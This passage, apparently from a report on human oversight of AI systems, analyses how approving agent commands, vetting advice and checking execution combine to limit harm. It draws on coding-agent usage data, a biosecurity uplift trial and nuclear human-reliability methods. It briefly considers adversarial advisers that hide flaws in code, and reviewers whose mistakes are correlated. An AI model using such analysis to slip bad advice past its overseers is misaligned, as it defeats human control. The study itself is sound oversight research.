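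As with lenders who nearly always agree with a credit score, users who approve nearly every command aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are probably harmless. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single command. A plan is written in words the user can compare with what she wanted, whereas a command may be a line of code in the middle of a job. Many of the rejected plans were probably just not to the user's taste, so the 39% doesn't measure harms prevented. But it does show that the same people will reject a proposal when they are able to judge it.

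The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. As of June, nearly half of the active users who run the agent from a command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for this kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced users of AI agents give manual approval less often, but they interrupt more. According to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from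 checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is sensible if mistakes show up early and are easy to undo, but it doesn't stop a command that deletes a database in half a second.

Users look much less passive in SWE-chat (2026), a separate collection of about 18,000 real sessions from 707 public software projects, up to early September. In the Claude Code sessions analysed, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of prompt turns, and only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the saved version. The two sets of figures are compatible because people approve individual steps with little scrutiny and then object to the result. That is usually safe in programming, where they can throw away bad code before anyone uses it. But they don't catch everything. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many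 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines as changes written by people alone.

Interviews help explain the numbers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. Most gave it small jobs that it finished quickly, then checked the result. When they spotted a mistake halfway through, correcting the agent often didn't work, and one developer reported having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

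Afterwards they relied on shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, while others skimmed the code or looked at the test results instead. One used two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their caution depended on what was at stake. A developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on. Several put much of their effort into the start of the job, listing things the agent must never delete or settling the plan in detail. Dhanorkar and colleagues count this as oversight too, and it is closer to choosing the question than to carrying out the answer.

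The developers also trusted agents most where they knew least. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, because the code "looked legit" to them. Without an agent, not knowing Go would have delayed the feature, whether it was good or bad. An agent that does the work supplies the missing skill as well as the advice, so it removes an obstacle that an adviser leaves in place.

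### When the person can't carry it out

Someone who wants to do harm won't stop himself, and nobody else is there to stop him in time, so a lack of skill may be the only one of the three obstacles left. The best evidence on this obstacle is a randomised trial of laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to deliver genes.

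Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones, but they could try as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

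With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled results from all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimate that the models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success less likely or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit fits the data best. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

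The records suggest why good general knowledge helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often named the wrong DNA sequences or materials for another task. Participants with a model submitted their first orders sooner, but didn't get them right more often. A novice can't easily tell which of the model's suggestions is wrong, so mistakes missed in vetting led to failures in carrying out the work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

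Work at a computer seems to be different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study from this year that tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If both results hold, the remaining obstacle is mostly physical.

It is uncertain how long this result will hold. The trial used models from mid-2025, adding GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and today's models are much stronger. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do. However, the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and didn't make them combine the tasks into one project, so a lone novice would face obstacles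 that they didn't.

A high failure rate protects better against one person than against many. If each novice has a 5% chance of success and 20 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Lack of skill also blocks good uses of the advice. It can stop a would-be poisoner from making poison, but it can also stop a small town from running a better water treatment that would reduce the lead in its water.

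The person who wants the result also doesn't need to acquire the skill. He can hire someone who has it, but that person may ask what the work is for and refuse to do it, and so has a final say too. An automated laboratory might not provide this second check. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers have already shown that systems built on language models can plan and carry out physical experiments. If such a laboratory accepts orders from strangers, whoever decides which orders it will run takes over the check that the customer's lack of skill used to provide.

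## How stakes and shared mistakes change which check matters

Two managers can agree on how often reviewers miss bad advice and how often operators stop it, yet disagree about which check to pay for. One may expect the reviewer and the operator to miss different mistakes, while the other expects them to miss the same ones. They may also have different losses in mind. Given some numbers, the removal test can account for both differences.

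### The removal test in numbers

The expected harm from one question is

expected harm = q × v × e × L

where q is the chance that the question draws harmful advice, v is the chance that vetting misses it, e is the chance that execution doesn't stop it, and L is the loss if it takes effect. All the numbers for the water utility in the examples below are invented.

The utility chooses its questions with care, and 5% of them get harmful advice. Vetting misses 30% of that advice, and the person who carries it out fails to stop half of what reaches her. The chance of harm per question is therefore 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. Question choice is the decisive check, because if anyone could ask anything, 20% of questions would get harmful advice and the risk would rise fourfold, to 3%. Removing vetting instead would raise the risk 3.3-fold, and removing human execution would double it.

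This ranking depends on the 20%, which is the hardest number to measure. The utility can estimate v by planting mistakes, but it rarely learns what its staff would have asked without limits. If the true figure were 10%, removing question choice would only double the risk, and vetting would matter most.

Higher stakes alone don't change the ranking of the checks, because the size of the loss cancels out of the comparison. Removing vetting multiplies the expected harm by 3.3 whether a bad dose costs a thousand pounds or a billion. The ranking does change if a large loss is also harder to limit or undo, because that makes the check at execution less effective.

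Suppose the engineer changes one of 20 equal districts first, and the samples lead her to stop a bad change 95% of the time. When she stops, the city suffers a twentieth of the full loss, L. The average loss from bad advice that reaches her is 0.05 × L + 0.95 × L/20, or just under a tenth of L. Removing her would raise that average about tenfold, so execution would be the decisive check. But if the damage appeared only after all 20 districts had changed, removing her would make no difference.

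### When the same person checks twice

In the first calculation, different people vetted the advice and carried it out. At a small utility, the engineer may do both. By the time she turns the valve, she has decided that the advice is sound, so suppose she again misses 95% of the errors she missed when vetting it. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.01425, nearly double what it was.

| Check removed | Risk with separate people | Risk if one person vets and acts |
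|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 1.43% |
| Question choice | 3.0% (4 times as high) | 5.7% (4 times) |
| Vetting | 2.5% (3.3 times) | 2.5% (1.75 times) |
| Execution | 1.5% (2 times) | 1.5% (1.05 times) |

The figures without vetting assume that she would still stop half of the harmful advice if she first saw it when carrying it out. Turning the valve is the same act in both columns, but it adds less protection in the second. Each of her two checks now seems to add less because the other would stop some of the same harmful advice. A utility that dropped both for that reason would raise the risk 3.5-fold, to 5%.

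Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate this kind of overlap. Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, gives methods for estimating how often people make errors that affect a plant's safety equipment. It sorts pairs of tasks into five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the chance that someone fails the second task if the two tasks are independent, and each formula gives the chance of failing it after the first has failed.

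| Dependence | Formula | If k is 50% | If k is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 50% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 52.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 57% | 15% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 75% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Dependence weakens a check most when the check is excellent by itself. A reviewer who misses one mistake in 100 on her own misses half of them at high dependence, and even low dependence makes her six times as likely to miss one. The engineer's 95% lies between high and complete dependence.

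These levels rest on little data. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades, according to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park rewrite the five formulas of THERP, the handbook's method, as one formula in which the degree of dependence can be anything from 0% to 100%. They estimate that degree using data from students who operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%.

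Each of those estimates comes from only 12 to 16 students, and one of the two 100% figures comes from a single student who failed both steps. Yang and Park also assume that a student would fail the second step only once in 1,000 times if the first step had no effect on it. That rate is probably too low, since between 6% and 33% of the students failed the first step. If it were 20%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to zero. The results are preliminary, but they give no reason to treat a person's second check as independent of her first.

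### What makes a second look independent

Someone who makes one error isn't always more likely to make another. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, distinguish a slip by someone who understands the situation from a mistake by someone who misunderstands it. If the engineer means to enter 150 kilograms and types 15, she will probably notice the error the next time she looks. If she believes that more polyphosphate always lowers lead, she will approve the bad dose and then add it to the water for the same reason.

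A new reviewer or a long pause may not help, because colleagues can share a belief for years. Whaley and Kelly argue that information breaks dependence when it is good enough to change someone's understanding of the situation. They give the example of a shut-down reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. To estimate how close the plant had come to core damage, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had to consider what would have happened if the operators had not believed that the water level was falling.

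In that case the pumps would have started drawing in vapour and set off alarms, and the operators would have had 70 minutes to add water. Whaley and Kelly therefore count a failure to add water as independent of the failure to notice the leak, even though the same crew would have been responsible for both tasks. That seems to overstate the independence, since people who disbelieved one instrument might disbelieve another. Whaley and Kelly accept that information has no effect if people explain it away. The Tupolev crew over Überlingen had new information when TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but they still descended.

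An early error can even make a later one less likely. In the coding study, people fixed more hidden mistakes just after they had seen the agent's code fail. With a newer method that NRC published in 2021, analysts examine how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, so they can account for differences like these. A lead reading from the trial district is the engineer's equivalent of the reactor alarm. It can make her second look valuable, as long as she reads it before she decides what to do next.

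### Mistakes that strangers share

Two people who have never met can also miss the same things because some questions are hard for everyone. Ghanem sets out the arithmetic. The chance that an adviser makes a mistake and a reviewer misses it is

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from one question to the next.

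Suppose that half of the utility's questions are easy. The adviser gets 1% of these wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of the mistakes. On the hard half, the adviser is wrong 9% of the time and the reviewer misses 50% of the mistakes. Averaged over all the questions, the two rates are 5% and 30%, as in the first calculation. Multiplying these averages gives 1.5% as the share of answers that are harmful and get past the reviewer, but the true share is 2.3%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is the covariance between the adviser's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate.

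If the reviewer instead misses 10% of the mistakes on hard questions and 50% on easy ones, wrong answers get through on only 0.7% of all questions. Her average miss rate is the same, but the risk is less than a third of what it was. The utility should therefore choose a reviewer for her skill on questions that are hard for the adviser, even if a colleague has a better overall record.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem argues that a shared AI model makes this worse. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, treats a reviewing organisation as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet that standard while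 both relying on the same company's model. Ghanem also cites a finding that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so replacing an AI reviewer with a better one may add less protection than you would expect from its accuracy.

### How much credit engineers give a person

The handbook estimates that a person checking routine work misses one error in ten with a written list and one in five without one. If she takes an active part, for example by making her own measurements, she misses one in 100. A second checker of the same routine task misses half of the errors that reach him, and the handbook counts no further benefit from a third.

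SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC uses, gives some credit to a third checker but applies higher levels of dependence. Dependence has to be at least moderate for the second checker and at least high for the third, unless the analyst can justify less. Whaley and Kelly explain that this rule is for checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, especially if they know and trust one another and don't use a form. If each checker would miss 10% of errors alone and the first checks independently, then at these minimum levels the three miss 10%, 23% and 55% of the errors that reach them. About 1.3% of errors get past all three, which is 13 times the 0.1% expected if all three were independent.

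Nuclear analysts also often set a minimum, such as one in 100,000, for the combined probability of a series of human failures. Otherwise, an analyst could make almost any accident look impossible by adding enough reviewers to the calculation.

Chemical companies use a stricter rule. In layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 book, engineers take how often something goes wrong and multiply it by the failure rate of each protective layer. A layer counts only if it can stop the accident by itself, doesn't depend on another layer or on whatever started the accident, and can be audited. A person who responds to an alarm can count if the alarm is clear and she has training, written instructions and enough time to act. Engineers then usually assume that she fails about one time in ten, but they give her no credit for catching a problem that her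 own mistake started.

By this standard, an engineer who asks the question, vets the answer and changes the dose is at most one layer, and she isn't a layer at all if the trouble began with her misunderstanding. A plant operator could count as another if he took his own tap samples and had written orders to restore the old dose if lead reached 0.010 milligrams per litre. He wouldn't count if he relied on the adviser's summary of the readings, because one faulty adviser could then mislead both of them.

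These methods are a better guide to how checks combine than to how often a reviewer of AI advice will fail. Bell and Swain (1983) write in the handbook's companion, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, that most of the handbook's error rates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Most also concern people following rules, such as the one-in-100 chance of skipping a step in a long procedure without boxes to tick. The handbook had relatively little on errors of interpretation or judgement, which are the main risk in vetting. Bell and Swain also leave out sabotage, so their figures don't cover an adviser that tries to get bad advice past the reviewer.

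### How good vetting has to be

Suppose the adviser's recommendations are good nine times in ten. A good one is worth 10 to the city, and a bad one costs L. If the reviewer never blocks good advice, acting on what she approves is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L × (share of bad advice she misses)

This beats ignoring the adviser only if she catches more than 1 − 9/(0.1 × L) of the bad advice. The table also gives the share she has to catch if a second person has a chance to stop what she misses:

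| Loss from bad advice, L | Vetting alone | Then a separate person who stops half of the rest | Then the same person, who stops 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | No vetting needed | 5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 82% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Giving the same person a second look hardly changes how reliable vetting has to be. A separate person helps more, but when the loss is 10,000, the reviewer must still catch all but about one in 55 bad recommendations.

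In the experiments, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden mistakes, which would be enough at a loss of 100 but far too few at 1,000, where the requirement is 91%. The law students with an assistant noticed 94% of the excessive claims, which would be enough at 1,000 but not at 10,000. If a reviewer also blocks half of the good advice, the requirement at 1,000 rises to 95.5%, and the students' rate would no longer be enough.

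Even a reviewer who is good enough may struggle to prove it. To show with 95% confidence that she catches more than 99.1% of bad advice, she would have to catch about 330 planted mistakes in a row. If the advice is about something a city does once in a generation, nobody will have 330 realistic cases to test her with.

High stakes can also make people worse at checking. Bell and Swain double the error rates of experienced staff under moderately high stress for step-by-step tasks, and multiply them by five for tasks that involve decisions or keeping track of several things at once. The off-switch game assumed the opposite, that a person is least likely to err when the most is at stake. A reviewer who misses 2% of bad advice on an ordinary day might miss 10% in an emergency. With a loss of 1,000 at stake, her checking would go from comfortably good enough to not quite good enough.

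Average accuracy can hide this problem from an organisation. Chatrath and colleagues' method for deciding how much human review an AI system needs starts from a target for average reliability, but a buyer can add a limit on the worst losses. For example, the buyer could cap conditional value at risk, the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases. To do this, the buyer needs to know how large those losses are and how often they occur. Chatrath and colleagues' medical study used 750 cases. If a disastrous answer comes up once in 10,000 cases, a test of that size has about a 93% chance of including none.

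Improving the questions can help more than improving the reviewer. If clearer questions raised the share of good recommendations from 90% to 99%, the detection rate needed at a loss of 10,000 would fall from 99.1% to 90.1%. However, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which would offset some of the gain.

### Verifiability and stakes together

The calculations and experiments suggest a different leading check for each combination of verifiability and stakes. The table is a synthesis that nobody has tested as a whole:

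| | Small or reversible loss | Large or permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Sorting customer complaints. Leading check: vetting a random sample | Working out how many kilograms of phosphate a whole city needs each day. Leading check: vetting every answer, by someone who does the sum afresh |
| **Hard to check** | Picking which treatment to try first in the test rig. Leading check: execution in small steps | Changing a whole city's water treatment at once. Leading check: question choice, including the choice not to ask |

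When answers are easy to check and losses are small, checking a sample shows whether the adviser is generally reliable, and staff can correct individual errors later. Cigna's claim denials are an exception. Each claim was easy to check and each bill was small compared with the company's turnover, but hundreds of thousands of small losses add up to a large one, and they may fall on people who had no say in how many cases to check. The most important decision was whether to send whole classes of claims through the process.

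For a calculation that affects a whole city, vetting can reach the 99% or higher reliability that the stakes require, because two people who each do the sum from scratch will rarely make the same mistake. But an answer can pass every test of the question asked and still cause a disaster, as with the garage fusion generator. Vetting is therefore the most important check here only if the harm would show up as a wrong answer to the question.

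The check at execution matters most when an answer is hard to judge in advance but little is lost by trying it. This check fails for the drivers in Braess's paradox, because no driver can discover the harm they do together by trying a route alone. Someone has to look at everyone's journeys at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between oversight of single outputs as they appear and systemic oversight, in which people study the combined results over days or weeks and then change the system. For the map, that could mean asking it to shorten the average journey instead of each driver's own.

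In the last cell, question choice matters most, largely because vetting can't reach the required detection rate and execution can't undo the harm. Petrov's false alarm doesn't fit this rule neatly, because nobody had asked the warning system a question that night. Its designers had made their choice earlier, when they left room for an officer's judgement.

Petrov also lacked time, which the table leaves out. Ghanem lists five criteria for deciding how far an AI may act without people: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. The table treats reversibility as part of stakes and also leaves out adversaries, who can move an answer from one row to the other. Code that is easy to test when its author is honest is hard to check if the author has hidden a flaw in it, though the dosing sum is easy to check whoever supplies it.

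### Changing the question to change the cell

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria favoured questions whose answers can be checked and reversed. People who follow these criteria avoid the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Someone whose question falls in that cell can often move out of it by asking for something else.

The engineer could make the loss smaller by asking for a treatment that she can try in one district and reverse, instead of the best treatment for the whole city. If she stops 95% of bad changes after they have reached a twentieth of the city, the average loss from a bad change falls from 10,000 to 975. Vetting then has to catch about 91% of bad advice instead of 99.1%. If the full loss is 1,000, the share falls from 91% to about 8%, which almost any reviewer could manage. These figures ignore any losses from waiting, and the approach only works for changes that can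 be made in steps. A new treatment works that serves the whole city, for example, can't be tried in one district first.

Another way is to make the answer easier to check. Instead of asking "Which treatment is best?", she could ask how much lead each of six harvested pipes will release after eight weeks under each treatment, and then measure it. But this question leaves out the rest of the city's pipes and the sewage works, so she has to be careful not to treat the checked answer as an answer to her original question.

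Splitting a plan into parts has a similar drawback, because it leaves out how the parts combine. She can ask separately how they combine, but the answer may be as hard to check as the original plan.

The choice of question can also raise the stakes or make mistakes harder to catch. A manager who asks for one plan for all 20 districts, ready to announce on Friday, replaces a series of small trials with one large gamble and leaves the reviewer less time. Asking for a summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself makes the answer quicker to read but harder to check.

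The first calculation may have understated the importance of choosing the question, because that choice also affects the other two checks. It assumed that without limits on questions, more questions would draw harmful advice but the other checks would work as well as before. Suppose people also asked for plans that are harder to judge and reverse, so that vetting missed 60% of the harmful advice and execution failed to stop 80% of what vetting missed. The risk would then be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6%, nearly 13 times the original 0.75% rather than four times.

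A loan officer who receives only a credit score can't change the question, but the lender could ask the credit agency to send the main reasons with each score. The officer could then compare those reasons with the applicant's file.
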